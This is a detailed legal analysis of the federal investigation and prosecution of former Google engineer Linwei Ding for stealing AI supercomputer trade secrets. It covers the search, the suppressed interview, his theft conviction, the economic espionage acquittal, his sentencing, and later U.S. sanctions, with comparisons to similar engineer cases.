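A company usually has no subpoena power until it sues. In xAI's case against OpenAI, Judge Rita Lin said xAI should have investigated the facts before suing, but other people held much of the evidence it needed. A grand jury can collect such evidence before anyone files a charge. But prosecutors and jurors must keep the proceedings secret, so the company that made the referral may not learn what the grand jury found. This secrecy may also be why the Justice Department mentions search warrants but no subpoenas in Ding's superseding indictment.

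### Flights, passports and airports

Airlines must send passenger details to U.S. Customs and Border Protection before an international flight leaves the country, so federal investigators can find out about a trip that an employer cannot see. Google did not know about Ding's one-way ticket to Beijing. The Wire China reported that the FBI learned of it around the time of the referral, but did not report how.

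FBI agents can arrest a person in public without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe he committed a federal felony, or they can ask a judge for an arrest warrant. They can't detain someone just for having a plane ticket. After an arrest, prosecutors generally have 30 days to obtain an indictment. If agents had arrested Ding on January 6, the deadline would have been February 5. Leaving him free gave prosecutors an extra month to study his devices and accounts before the grand jury indicted him on March 5.

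Taking Ding's passport was a middle course. The agents told him that he should probably change his flight, because he would not get the passport back in time. He could have asked a Chinese consulate for a new one, so taking it made it harder for him to leave but not impossible. It seems to have been enough, since he was still at home when agents arrested him two months later. After the verdict, the judge found that he was not a flight risk, Bloomberg Government reported.

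Agents can also collect evidence at the airport, because the government can search travelers' belongings without a warrant when they cross the border, including on their way out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys' Bulletin* (2009) included an article on border searches in trade secret cases. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited warrantless phone searches at the border to looking for digital contraband, such as images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors might argue that stolen chip designs are contraband too, but getting a warrant is safer.

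### Evidence in China

Both U.S. trade secret offenses apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a U.S. national or if someone acted in the United States to further the crime, according to the Congressional Research Service. The statute treats permanent residents like citizens for this purpose. Ding met both conditions. He had been a permanent resident since 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and he had copied files in California.

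Getting evidence from abroad is much harder. Under a legal assistance agreement in force since 2001, American prosecutors can ask China for bank records or witness interviews in criminal cases. But China may refuse requests it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security, and a 2018 Chinese law forbids people and companies in China from giving evidence to foreign authorities without official approval. A request about a Chinese AI start-up would also reveal the investigation to the Chinese government.

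In some cases a request might yield nothing even if China agreed to help. In Pekingnology's *Ex-prosecutor says Chinese law enforcement unable to access WeChat history via Tencent*, a former Chinese prosecutor says investigators there can't get chat history from Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, and have to extract it from phones. The newsletter expected most readers not to believe this. But American agents are even less likely to get messages from Tencent, so in practice they need a phone or computer that belonged to someone in the conversation.

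A recent case outside AI shows these limits. Prosecutors charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries with economic espionage, but they never got a verdict against Pangang. The Justice Department dropped the 15-year-old case on July 13, 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. It did so "with prejudice", which means prosecutors can't bring the same charges again.

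### Who approves an espionage charge

FBI agents can recommend charges, but prosecutors decide which to bring. A local US Attorney can charge trade secret theft (section 1832) without approval from Washington, but needs approval from the head of the National Security Division to charge economic espionage (section 1831). The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors also requires this approval when a charge under another law relies on an economic espionage violation.

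The rule began in 1996, when Attorney General Janet Reno promised Congress in writing that for five years a senior official would approve every prosecution under the new Economic Espionage Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1122*. The promise expired in October 2001, and the Attorney General then renewed the requirement for economic espionage only. A later regulation, which FindLaw still publishes, let any of four officials approve a charge, including the Attorney General, but under the current manual only one official can.

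The difference makes sense, because an espionage charge accuses someone of helping a foreign government and can affect relations with that country. The charge also affects how people see engineers who were born there. The Wire China noted that most prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin under the "China Initiative" failed, and that rights groups criticized them. The Biden administration ended the program in 2022.

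Prosecutors added the espionage counts 11 months after they first charged Ding, which gave investigators time to search what they had seized for evidence about the Chinese government. Two lawyers from the National Security Division signed the new indictment. The case also went through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint body of the Justice and Commerce Departments, according to a U.S. Department of Justice announcement. A senior official approved the espionage counts, but that did not settle whether the evidence was strong enough, and the judge later acquitted Ding of them.

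### Three hours in a car

Prosecutors could use the devices agents found in the search of Ding's home at trial, but they lost the use of his statements because of how agents questioned him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the morning of the search in its order of June 24, 2025.

On a Saturday, 18 police officers and FBI agents knocked on Ding's door. When nobody answered, they broke it down with a battering ram and met Ding on the stairs. Several had their guns drawn, and he could see laser sights on his body. They handcuffed him and put him in a marked police car. His wife and five-year-old son had to wait outside for about half an hour, then went back in and stayed in a room on the third floor.

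Two FBI agents removed the handcuffs. They told Ding that he was not under arrest and that talking to them was voluntary, then moved him to an unmarked car. He asked to go to the police station, "where it's safe", and was told it was a bit of a drive. He also asked to talk inside the house, but the agents said the search would take time. They questioned him in the car until about 9:30, apart from an escorted eight-minute bathroom break.

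Nobody gave him Miranda warnings, which tell a suspect that he may remain silent and have a lawyer. The dispute was over whether he was in custody, which a person can be without being under arrest. A court looks at the circumstances and asks whether a reasonable person would have felt free to end the questioning and leave. What the agents privately intended does not matter. Judge Vince Chhabria combined two lists of factors from earlier Ninth Circuit cases:

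| Factor | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| How officers summoned him | At gunpoint; even the move to the second car was more like an order than an invitation |
| Whether they confronted him with evidence | Several times, agents contrasted his answers with evidence they already had |
| Surroundings | A car controlled by police, away from his family |
| Length | About 3 hours and 15 minutes; earlier rulings put two and a half hours at the high end |
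| Pressure | Drawn guns, handcuffs, and no permission to go elsewhere |

Prosecutors wanted Judge Chhabria to consider only what happened after Ding agreed to change cars. Chhabria replied that Ding could choose between two cars but could not leave. Prosecutors also relied on the agents' statement that Ding was "free", and Chhabria asked, "Free to do what?" The agents had never told Ding that he could leave or stop the interview, and they had said he was free to travel while taking his passport.

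Ding also argued that the agents should have stopped questioning him when he mentioned a lawyer. He had said he could get one at any time if he became uncomfortable. The judge took this to mean he might want a lawyer later, and noted that police do not have to ask a suspect to clarify an ambiguous remark.

The passwords were a harder question, because Ding had given them during the same unlawful interview. He first asked to see the warrant, which covered his devices, and gave the passwords after some discussion. When police fail to give Miranda warnings, courts exclude the suspect's statements but usually not the physical evidence those statements led to. Ding's lawyers therefore argued that the passwords were testimony.

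Chhabria asked what Ding's knowledge of the passwords revealed. In a 2012 case from another appeals court, a suspect who unlocked encrypted drives would have been admitting that he knew about the hidden files and controlled them. Ding's passwords opened his own phone and computers, and being able to unlock one's own phone is not incriminating. The reasoning might not have worked for an unmarked drive from a closet in a shared house, where knowing the password could be the main evidence of who owned it.

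The defense also said the defendant had given in because he needed the bathroom and the agents had no water for him. The judge did not think this had overcome his will. In the cases the judge cited for comparison, police had questioned a nearly comatose hospital patient, held a man for more than five days, or beaten a suspect.

Prosecutors lost less than it might seem. According to The Wire China, Ding told the agents that he took the notes "only for my career" and had not tried to sell anything. When they asked whether Google might consider his Chinese company a competitor, he said he hadn't thought of it that way. Prosecutors could have used these statements to argue that he meant to benefit from the files, but his lawyers could have cited them as evidence that he meant Google no harm. If he had testified differently at trial, prosecutors could still have used the statements to challenge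 his honesty.

The agents could easily have avoided this mistake. They could have read him his rights, though he might then have stopped talking, or interviewed him somewhere he was actually free to leave. In a case with weaker evidence from the devices, losing the interview could have mattered much more.

### Whether the government ever noticed first

In the AI and self-driving cases discussed here, federal agents never publicly identified the thief before his employer did. Apple, Google and xAI each started with their own logs, a colleague's report or a departing employee's odd behavior. Waymo started with a misdirected email, and Valeo with a shared screen.

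Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, according to trial testimony reported by The Wire China, but FBI agents would normally see none of these records until the company shared them. Agents are more likely to notice something outside the company, such as an engineer presenting a start-up at a public event in Beijing. Nobody has said publicly who told Google about Ding's presentation. A government source is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

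Agents may discover other victims once they start searching. They found papers at Zhang's home from Marvell, his employer before Apple. In the Ghandali case, agents investigating the theft of Google's documents allegedly found photographs of a second company's documents. Prosecutors do not say whether that company already suspected Mohammadjavad Khosravi. If it did not, this would be the closest any of these cases comes to the government noticing a theft before the company did.

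The FBI also warns employers about Chinese talent programs, which offer money and other support to people who bring expertise from abroad. Ding applied to one in Shanghai in December 2023, but the warning could hardly have helped Google catch him, because he hid his Chinese companies from Google and applied about 19 months after his first upload.

Such documents can be useful to a company that finds them. In a case outside AI, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that an employer removed an engineer named Liming Li from the building, searched his work laptop, and found a folder called "ChinaGovernment" with papers about a talent program. The extent of what he had became clear only when FBI agents later searched his home and found millions of files that belonged to two companies.

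### What the searches added in Ding's case

Google's logs showed that Ding had uploaded files, but not what he had done with them afterward. The search of his account under a warrant showed that he had kept them despite his affidavit. After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice described evidence that he had downloaded the files in December 2023. That evidence probably came from the seized computer or the account's records.

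The source of the rest of the evidence is less clear. The superseding indictment quotes Ding's company papers and his talent-program application but does not specify where investigators found them, and The Wire China does not link the WeChat messages to a particular search. Some of this material could have come from Ding's work laptop and phone, which Google had collected two days before the search and may have given to the FBI.

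The WeChat messages almost certainly came from a device, since American investigators had little chance of getting them from Tencent. His personal phone and computers are the most likely source, which would make his passwords especially useful. The company papers and the application could have come from those devices or from his accounts. Prosecutors had at least one internal Zhisuan document within two months of the searches, because the first indictment quoted it, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

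Investigators separately discovered the false email account in a Google vice president's name. *Google Worker In IP Theft Trial Impersonated Exec, Jury Hears* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that an FBI agent described the discovery to jurors on January 15, 2026. The account does not appear to be one of the two covered by the January 13 warrant, so investigators either found the emails on a device or made a further demand for the account's records.

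The searches helped the defense too. The Wire China reported that prosecutors had his devices and accounts for two years before the trial but offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened his notes after uploading them. Most of the papers about the Chinese government also dated from November and December 2023, months after the last theft he was charged with, and this timing became important in court.

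| Subject | What Google knew before January 6, 2024 | What federal agents added | Likely source of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied files | Uploads in its logs, with file names | More than 1,000 files still in his first account | Account warrant, January 13 (confirmed) |
| Later copies | No sign that it knew of any | Download to his own computer in December 2023 | Seized computer or account records |
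| Work in China | His presentation as Zhisuan's chief executive | Rongshu's job offer, WeChat messages and Zhisuan's internal papers | Devices for the messages; devices or accounts for the rest |
| Chinese government | No sign that it knew of any link | Talent-program application; memo about serving state-controlled bodies | Devices or accounts |
| False reference | Voice-changing program in laptop logs, perhaps not yet noticed | Email account in a vice president's name | A device or the email provider |
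| Whereabouts | Camera footage of an intern scanning his badge | Nothing further made public | None |
| Travel plans | His resignation, effective January 5 | One-way ticket to Beijing for January 7 | Not disclosed |

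## The Google case in court: conviction, partial acquittal, sentence and sanctions

Linwei Ding's trial began in San Francisco on January 12, 2026, before Judge Vince Chhabria, and lasted 11 days. Prosecutors had charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret. Both charges required proof that he had stolen a trade secret, so his lawyers could defeat both by showing that Google's documents contained none.

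### The argument over 105 documents

Ding had copied 1,255 documents, and prosecutors asked the jury to treat 105 of them as trade secrets. His lawyers replied that these 105 were not secret, that Google had not protected them properly, and that they had no value on their own, Bloomberg Government reported.

Defense lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents. A patent ends the secrecy of whatever it discloses, but it can describe a way of connecting chips without giving every detail of the version the company built. Prosecutors questioned an MIT computer science professor to show that Google's technology was not public and was extremely valuable, according to Law360.

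The defense disputed that Google had adequately protected the documents, pointing to its inconsistent labels and to how many people inside the company could open them. Wide access does not make a document public if everyone who can open it has a duty to keep it confidential, but it can make the company's precautions look careless.

The two sides disagreed most about the documents' value. Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the real value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure. A technical expert for the defense testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they were worth little to competitors. Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build. Both claims could be true, because a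 document might save a rival a year of failed designs even if the rival couldn't build a whole supercomputer from it. Saving a year is enough to give a secret economic value.

Prosecutors also had to prove Ding's intent. Two of them, Casey Boome and Molly Priedeman, described a man who wanted more from his career than his own skill could get him. In her closing argument, Priedeman compared the dates of the uploads with the dates of his business dealings. According to Bloomberg Government, she said Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail. Defense lawyer Grant Fondo replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That was a reason to doubt his intent, but it could not defeat the charge by itself, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is a crime even if the thief never uses the copy.

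In her opening for the defense, Krsulich told jurors that two powerful entities, Google and the government, had come together to target one person. Two days later, Chhabria warned the defense that this argument created a "grave danger" that he would let prosecutors use the statements from the FBI's interview in the car, which he had suppressed, according to Law360.

The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of January 28 and convicted Ding on all 14 counts the next day, after three hours in total, or less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents. Jurors were to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen, but they needed only one proven secret in each category to convict. The defense says the jury accepted only 15 alleged secrets, which would be about two per category.

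Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the Justice Department called the verdict the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The economic espionage conviction stood for less than seven months.

### Why the theft convictions survived

In February, Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him on every count or order a new trial. A judge deciding whether to overturn a guilty verdict for lack of evidence must resolve every doubt about the evidence in the prosecution's favor, and may overturn the verdict only if no rational juror could have reached it.

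In one request for a new trial, Ding's lawyers said prosecutors had improperly excluded people of Chinese descent from the jury. Lawyers in a federal trial can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race or ethnic origin. Chhabria rejected the claim in June (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

On June 29 the judge also upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

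When Ding made the first uploads in May 2022, he was discussing a job at Rongshu and did not yet have a plan for Zhisuan. That timing became decisive for the economic espionage charges, but it hardly mattered for the theft charges, because the intended beneficiary could be anyone other than Google, including Ding himself.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts. They argued that the law applies only when a foreign government has sponsored or coordinated the theft, which nobody claimed had happened. Chhabria refused in June 2025. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that the word "espionage" in the section's title did not add a requirement missing from its text. He thus rejected the stricter reading suggested by the comment on the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction.

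In the same order, he said it seemed "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss an indictment generally has to assume its allegations are true, so prosecutors got the chance to prove the link to China at trial.

Chhabria ruled on August 20, 2026, that they had failed, and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The judge's argument starts from the rule that a thief must have the required intent when he commits the theft. If an engineer copies chip designs in March to use at her own start-up, and decides in October to offer the technology to a ministry, the March copying is not economic espionage because she was not trying to help a government when she copied the files.

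The thefts prosecutors presented to the jury were Ding's uploads between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023.

| Period | What Ding did with Google's files | Evidence of a link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploaded nearly 600 documents | None from this period; he was talking to a private start-up |
| Early 2023 to April 2023 | Uploaded a second batch | None from this period; he was pitching to private investors |
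| September and October 2023 | No known copying | First signs that he wanted to work with state bodies |
| November 2023 | No known copying | Meetings with a state-owned company and local officials; list of state customers he hoped to win |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the earlier files to his own computer | Application to a government talent program |

According to the evidence, Ding reported in early November that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would help invest 10 million yuan in his start-up if Lu Qi, the founder of MiraclePlus, took part in some form. The next day he met officials at a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also agreed to apply jointly with a university institute in Sichuan for national and provincial research projects, according to The Wire China. At the investor conference later that month, he listed a state-owned supercomputer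 maker and a government ministry's think tank in his slides as prospective customers.

Ding had also shown his employees slides about China's policies for its AI industry. According to the US Department of Justice, he said in his talent-program application that Zhisuan's product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

Boome argued that jurors could infer Ding's earlier intent from this evidence. At a hearing in June, he said a reasonable jury could find that as early as May 2022 Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies. At an earlier hearing, he had said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could believe Ding already had in mind what he did months later, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*.

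This is a reasonable way to prove intent in many cases. People rarely write down why they are stealing something, so jurors have to infer intent from later conduct. But the inference gets weaker as more time passes between the theft and that conduct, and as other explanations become available. Ding's first uploads came about 16 months before the earliest of this evidence. At the time of those uploads, Rongshu was working on encryption and data security. Ding had not yet thought of building a supercomputer, so he could hardly have been planning to sell one to the government.

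The inference is stronger for the last uploads, in April 2023, because by then Ding was trying to raise money for such a system. Even so, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reported that Chhabria thought it "very hard" to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that he had this intent in April. The known investors he approached that April were private firms.

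The judge also doubted that the later evidence proved much about Ding's intentions even in the autumn. Nothing at the trial indicated that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the trade secrets themselves to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that he had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

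I find this part of the reasoning less convincing than the argument about dates. A company that sells a government a better supercomputer profits from the sale and also benefits the government. The statute covers any kind of benefit, and a supplier that cares only about payment can still know that its customer will gain. But the acquittal does not depend on this point. If Ding formed his plans for the state only after the uploads, it doesn't matter whether those plans would have met the statute's requirements.

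Ding's lack of skill as a businessman also seems to have helped him. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the ruling said the evidence showed something "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) says that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government. This is probably because someone who keeps improvising is less likely to have had a plan from the start.

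### The December download

Prosecutors had another way to connect the theft with the Chinese state. They had evidence that Ding had plans for the government when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, but this argument required the download itself to count as a theft.

Chhabria did not see how moving files that Ding had already stolen "to a different medium" could be another theft. He accepted that prosecutors could charge each upload separately because each contained different information, but the download contained nothing new. Prosecutors struggled to answer consistently. In May one of them called the uploads and the download "two separate instances of the same crime", but in June Priedeman called them different means of committing the same crime.

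The statute gives prosecutors more support than this exchange suggests. It lists downloading a trade secret without authorization as one way to commit the offense, alongside uploading and copying. It also covers possessing a trade secret known to be stolen, and the U.S. Department of Justice cited that provision in the superseding indictment. On that theory, Ding was still committing a crime in November 2023, when he had Google's files in his account and met with the state-owned company.

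Chhabria also told prosecutors they had not argued to the jury that the December download was theft. This objection was harder to overcome. A court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory the jurors never considered, since nobody knows whether all 12 would have accepted it. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

Prosecutors won a similar case in New York against Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer who started two businesses in China to make turbine seals. He asked local Chinese governments for funding and explained how the businesses fitted China's national plans. As in Ding's trial, prosecutors called an expert to explain the Chinese government's priorities, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. Zheng also argued that he had meant to benefit himself and not China, but the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that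 the evidence was sufficient, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*.

A defendant can therefore want both to profit and to benefit a government. But the appeals court was reviewing a conviction for conspiracy, which consists mainly of an agreement. To prove conspiracy, prosecutors have to show that the defendant intended to benefit the government when he joined the plan, which may be long after the first files were copied. Ding's prosecutors did not charge him with conspiracy, and they might have had trouble proving it because there was no sign that his colleagues knew about the stolen files.

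### Whether prosecutors treated China differently

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. The remark was not a ruling, and he indicated at the same hearing that he would probably let the espionage charges go ahead. To get charges dismissed for selective prosecution, a defendant has to show that prosecutors spared similar people of another race or nationality and did so on purpose. Defendants almost never manage this, partly because prosecutors hold most of the evidence.

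On theft, other cases do not support the remark, because they show that an engineer who takes secrets to an American competitor can face a federal investigation. Prosecutors charged Anthony Levandowski, whose start-up Uber bought, and the FBI searched the home of Xuechen Li, who had been leaving xAI for OpenAI.

The remark is harder to dismiss for the espionage counts. Many start-up founders look for public-sector customers and mention national policy in their slides, and prosecutors might have found the same behavior less suspicious in an engineer returning to France. But the Apple engineers who were allegedly going to Chinese companies faced only theft charges, so prosecutors do not add espionage charges to every case involving China. Boome told Ding's jury that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime, and that the crime was building a business on stolen technology and then offering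 to help a foreign government build the same thing.

### How financial loss affects the sentence

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The ten-year maximum for each count is a poor predictor of a first offender's sentence. Federal judges start from the sentencing guidelines, which assign each crime an offense level and convert it into a range of months. Judges must calculate this range but can depart from it.

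For trade secret theft, the level starts at 6 and rises mainly with the victim's financial loss. The table shows the effect for a first offender if nothing else changes the level.

| Loss to the owner | Offense level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|
| $6,500 or less | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
| More than $150,000 | 16 | 21 to 27 months |
| More than $1.5 million | 22 | 41 to 51 months |
| More than $9.5 million | 26 | 63 to 78 months |

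The guidelines use the greater of the actual loss and the loss the thief intended. Ding's lawyers argued that both were zero because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause it financial harm, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They cited the judge's own finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going.

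The defendant could be convicted of trade secret theft even though he intended no loss, because knowing that the owner will be injured is enough for a conviction. The sentencing guidelines count only financial harm that a defendant purposely tried to inflict. An engineer can copy designs to get rich in Shanghai, knowing that this may hurt Google, without wanting Google to lose money.

Prosecutors in such cases can also cite the cost of developing the secret, which the guidelines allow judges to consider when estimating loss. Google spent millions of dollars on this technology, and a loss estimate above $1.5 million would have meant a sentencing range of at least 41 months. But Google still has the technology, and if nobody uses the copy, the development cost greatly overstates the harm.

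Chhabria used a sentencing range of 0 to 6 months but decided it was too low, according to Infobae, which cited Bloomberg Law. He called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said Ding had hurt people along the way, Mint reported. He also wanted to deter Ding and others, and found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow". Twelve days earlier, he had described a "disorganized" effort. The two descriptions are compatible if he thought Ding copied files methodically but was bad at turning them into a business.

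The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding's lawyers wrote that he was the main caregiver for his eight-year-old son and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. They added that Zhisuan was defunct and that Ding might have to leave the United States. They also argued that the publicity was already enough to deter other engineers.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because an engineer who expects to succeed in China may not care about losing a career in California. But a longer sentence might not deter him either. He is likely to think more about whether his employer will notice the copying than about the length of a possible sentence.

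The sentencing guidelines are a poor fit for thefts like Ding's. If the FBI stops a thief before he can use the files, the loss may be close to zero even if he took a company's most valuable designs. A more competent thief with the same files would face years in prison. There is a case for treating them differently, because the second has done more damage. But a range that starts at no prison time gives little weight to a year of copying, a false affidavit and the risk that someone else would use the files, so Chhabria's decision to go above it seems right to me.

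The acquittal probably shortened the sentence. The sentencing guidelines set a minimum offense level of 14 when a thief knows or intends that a foreign government will benefit, which gives a range of at least 15 to 21 months. If the espionage convictions had stood, Chhabria would have had to go below the range to impose the same sentence.

In a separate case, engineer Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. He received 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice, nearly four times Ding's sentence. The two cases are not closely comparable, because the technology Gong stole included sensors for detecting nuclear missile launches.

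### The missing day, the restitution and the fine

The unusual length of Ding's sentence may be related to his immigration status. He is a permanent resident, and a theft offense with a prison term of at least one year can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to fight. A sentence of 364 days may avoid that label, though he could still face removal on other grounds. The shorter sentence doesn't necessarily mean less time in prison, because federal inmates can earn time off for good behavior only if their sentence is longer than a year. With a sentence of a year and a day, Ding could have been released after about ten months.

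Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, although the defense had argued that he owed nothing. Restitution can include what a victim spends mainly to help the government's investigation and prosecution, which the sentencing guidelines don't count as loss. The order is therefore consistent with a sentencing range based on little or no loss, even though a loss of $189,000 would have raised that range to 21 to 27 months. Most of the money probably covers Google's work for the FBI and prosecutors, because the Supreme Court's *Lagos* decision bars recovery for a company's own inquiry.

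Reports differ on the fine. Mint and NDTV Profit, both citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, put it at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. One figure probably has an extra or missing zero. Both are far below the legal maximum.

### What an appeal could change

Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal even though the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same crime. The jury had already convicted Ding, so an appeals court could restore that conviction without a second trial. He would then need a new sentence. If Chhabria had acquitted him before the jury reached a verdict, prosecutors could not have appealed.

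In such an appeal, the judges would examine the evidence afresh and read it in the prosecution's favor, as Chhabria had to. This standard makes it hard to justify an acquittal rather than to challenge one, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes it as demanding. Even with a favorable reading, the government still has to connect the uploads with plans that Ding is only known to have made months later.

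Ding could challenge the theft convictions, for example by arguing again that the documents were not trade secrets. The usual deadline for his notice of appeal was 14 days after the final judgment, and the government had 30 days to challenge the acquittal. Public reports do not make clear whether either side appealed.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and its investor

On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The sanctions may freeze their American assets and restrict their access to banks, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The department did not need a jury to impose the sanctions, which covered an investor that prosecutors had never charged.

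The department cited an early 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, evidently the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It had first used that act in February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian man, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies over trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

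The act applies to foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, benefit from or significantly support a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit are overseas. Sanctions can still hurt them if they need American banks, investors or suppliers.

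The act does not require a link to a foreign government, so the State Department could impose sanctions two months after the espionage acquittal without contradicting the acquittal. But the threat seems smaller given that the judge had also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product, and Ding's lawyers had said Zhisuan was defunct. The department may have wanted to discourage future investors more than to stop Zhisuan.

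MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Zhisuan. The State Department says the firm gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to a department fact sheet quoted in *US Blacklists Sam Altman's Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026) on the website Freedom Bunker. MiraclePlus said on October 20 that the sanctions had come without prior communication and that it was trying to have them lifted.

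The evidence at Ding's trial partly supports the department. In November 2023, he signed an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of his company, a stake for which MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000. But less than six weeks later, Google discovered his earlier uploads, and the deal may have collapsed before any payment. MiraclePlus may also mean that an affiliate, rather than the firm itself, made the investment. A payment record would settle most of the dispute.

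It is also uncertain how much MiraclePlus knew. Ding deceived the firm with a false reference, but his pitch openly promised to replicate Google's platform. An investor that hears such a promise from an engineer with a Google background should ask where the designs will come from and whether he still works at Google.

The sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus and the companies it backs than to Zhisuan. MiraclePlus's investments include the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, which are both considering listing in Hong Kong. Neither was sanctioned, but banks and investors may now hesitate to deal with a company that has a sanctioned shareholder.

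## How long each stage took across the cases

The table compares how long each stage took for seven engineers. A jury convicted Ding, and Zhang and Levandowski pleaded guilty, but the dates for the other four come from allegations. Where only the month is public, the interval is a range that allows for any day in that month.

| | Ding | Zhang | Wang | Chen | Levandowski | Li | Samaneh Ghandali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
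| First known taking | May 21, 2022 | April 28, 2018 | August 11, 2016 | June 2018 | By January 2016 | July 25, 2025 | August 2021 |
| First company alert | December 2–8, 2023 | April 30, 2018 | May 2018 | January 11, 2019 | December 2016 | August 11, 2025 | July 2023 |
| Company finds main body | December 29, 2023 | May 2, 2018 | Not public | January 2019 | By February 2017 | August 11, 2025 | Not public |
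| Company's referral | January 5, 2024 (reported) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| First known federal step | January 6, 2024 | June 22, 2018 | June 27, 2018 | January 22, 2019 | May 11, 2017 | August 27, 2025 | March 26, 2024 |
| Charge | March 5, 2024 | July 12, 2018 | April 11, 2023 | January 22, 2019 | August 2019 | None known | February 18, 2026 |
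| **Days** | | | | | | | |
| Detection lag | 560–566 | 2 | 628–658 | 195–224 | At least 305 | 17 | 669–725 |
| Discovery lag | 587 | 4 | Not public | 195–235 | At least 305 | 17 | Not public |
| Referral lag | 28–34 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Alert to first federal step | 29–35 | 53 | 27–57 | 11 | 131–161 | 16 | 243–269 |
| First federal step to charge | 59 | 20 | 1,749 | 0 | 812–842 | No charge known | 694 |

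The first federal step in Levandowski's case was the judge's request that prosecutors investigate. It is not public whether Apple knew before the FBI's search that Wang had its source code.

### What a short detection lag means

Only Zhang and Li have detection lags of less than six months. Zhang's burst of database activity began two days before he resigned, and Li uploaded files three days before he resigned, so Apple and xAI had little time to overlook anything. If Zhang had started on the day Wang allegedly did, Apple's detection lag would have been 627 days instead of two, even with the same suspicious supervisor. Apple and xAI may also have watched their files more closely than Google did.

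The figure also depends on what counts as the first taking. Zhang admitted removing circuit boards and a server before his leave, and counting from then would make his lag about a month. Li's lag could be longer too, because the FBI has not said what it found on his devices.

The lag can also be long even when an alert comes soon after the latest uploads. As with Ding, Google's alert about Samaneh Ghandali came in the same month as her last uploads, and the lag is long because of what Google had missed earlier.

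Detecting a theft within a few days can still be too slow to stop the files from spreading. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ghandali uploaded three documents on testing Google's phone chip on or after July 12, 2023. By July 16, the documents were allegedly on her sister's work laptop at another chip company. The indictment's dates are all approximate, so this interval could be off by a few days.

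### From the alert to a charge

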